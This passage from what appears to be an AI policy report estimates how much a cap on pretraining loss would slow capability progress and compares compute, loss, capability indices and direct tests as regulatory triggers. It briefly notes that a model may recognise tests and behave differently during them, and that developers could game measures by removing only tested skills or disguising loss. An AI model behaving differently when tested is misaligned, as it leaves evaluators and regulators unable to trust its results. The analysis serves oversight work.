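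### How much a cap on loss would slow progress

Ivanov estimated how quickly models improve when loss stays the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and fitted this formula:

index score = a + b·loss + c·release date

Here a, b and c are constants. Ivanov adjusted the losses for differences in vocabulary. The constant c, the yearly gain on the Epoch index at a fixed loss, was 6.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed loss was 52 percent as fast, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent. The choice of text for measuring loss made little difference.

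He concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if closed models behave like open ones. At 52 percent of the current pace, a capability level two years away would take 3.8 years to reach, giving safety researchers about 22 more months before Pachocki's milestone. If the true figure were 75 percent, they would gain only eight months.

The result would be the same if the index had a different zero or unit, because both cancel out when one growth rate is divided by another. It would change if a different index spaced the models differently.

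The real slowdown could be smaller for two reasons. The developers of the 19 models were free to improve pretraining, whereas labs under a cap would move people and compute into reinforcement learning. Progress at fixed loss can also come in bursts. GPT-4o and o3, released about a year apart, differ by 22 points, which is more than three years of progress at Ivanov's average rate, although the scores come from Anthropic's version of the index.

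The slowdown could also be larger than he estimates. Some open-weight models may have learned from the outputs of stronger closed models. If so, part of their progress at fixed loss came from the closed models' better pretraining, and a cap on every developer would remove that source of progress.

Ivanov does not see his result as an argument against the cap, since half the current pace may be better than no slowdown, or even the right amount. But a government that expected a cap on loss to stop progress would be wrong.

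### Choosing a measure for each decision

The measures become available at different points in a model's development and have different blind spots:

| Measure | When a developer has it | What it predicts best | What it misses | Easy ways to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | before training | loss, for a known training method | better algorithms | moving work outside the counted run |
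| Pretraining loss | during pretraining | general ability of models with similar post-training | reinforcement learning and specific skills | changing the end of pretraining or the training objective |
| Capability index | after post-training | results on similar benchmarks | skills that the benchmarks leave out | testing with too few tokens or a weak set-up |
| Direct tests of dangerous abilities | after post-training | success at the tested activity | dangers without a test | removing only the tested skill |

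Compute is the most useful measure for an inspector deciding which companies to watch, because it can be detected months before a model exists, but the least useful for judging how dangerous a finished model is. If McCandlish's figures are right, a law based on compute alone would apply to Grok 4 and miss most of the Claude models of 2026, including some of the strongest.

A capability index covers all of training but gives a less precise warning. In December 2025, GPT-5.2's uncertainty range on the Epoch index ran from 149 to 157, so the developer and its regulator could have disputed whether the model had crossed a limit of 153. The choice of benchmarks also matters, since Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of capability but not on a set of unusual programming problems.

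Direct tests come closest to the harm, but they become less informative as models improve. Understanding AI, a newsletter, explains that METR can put a firm upper bound on a model's ability only if its test set includes enough tasks that the model cannot solve. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

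Testing is also harder if a model recognises tests and behaves differently during them, because a good result may then be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Removing a tested skill can be good safety work or a way around the rule. Moonshot removed hacking material from its training data, which made its model weaker at a dangerous task, as a planner would want. But a developer that removed only the exact techniques in a known test would improve its score and leave most of the danger.

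A developer's choice of measure should depend partly on the consequences of a false alarm. When a threshold only triggers more testing, a false alarm wastes some staff time and compute, so an imprecise early measure such as loss is good enough. When a limit stops development, a false alarm can delay work by months, and a missed danger can do far more harm. The developer should therefore base the decision to stop on tests of the finished model, preferably run by people outside the company.

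A trigger could also combine two measures. Suppose OpenAI ran a full set of safety tests each time its loss fell by 0.02. It would test about every seven weeks at the pace of late 2026, and every 11 months at the earlier pace. But this rule would have required no new tests between GPT-4o and o3, whose losses differ by only 0.002. A second trigger at every five-point rise in the capability index would have required tests for both o1, which scored 15.5 points more than GPT-4o, and o3, which scored another 6.5. To avoid both triggers, a lab would have to disguise its loss and hide its finished model's capabilities.
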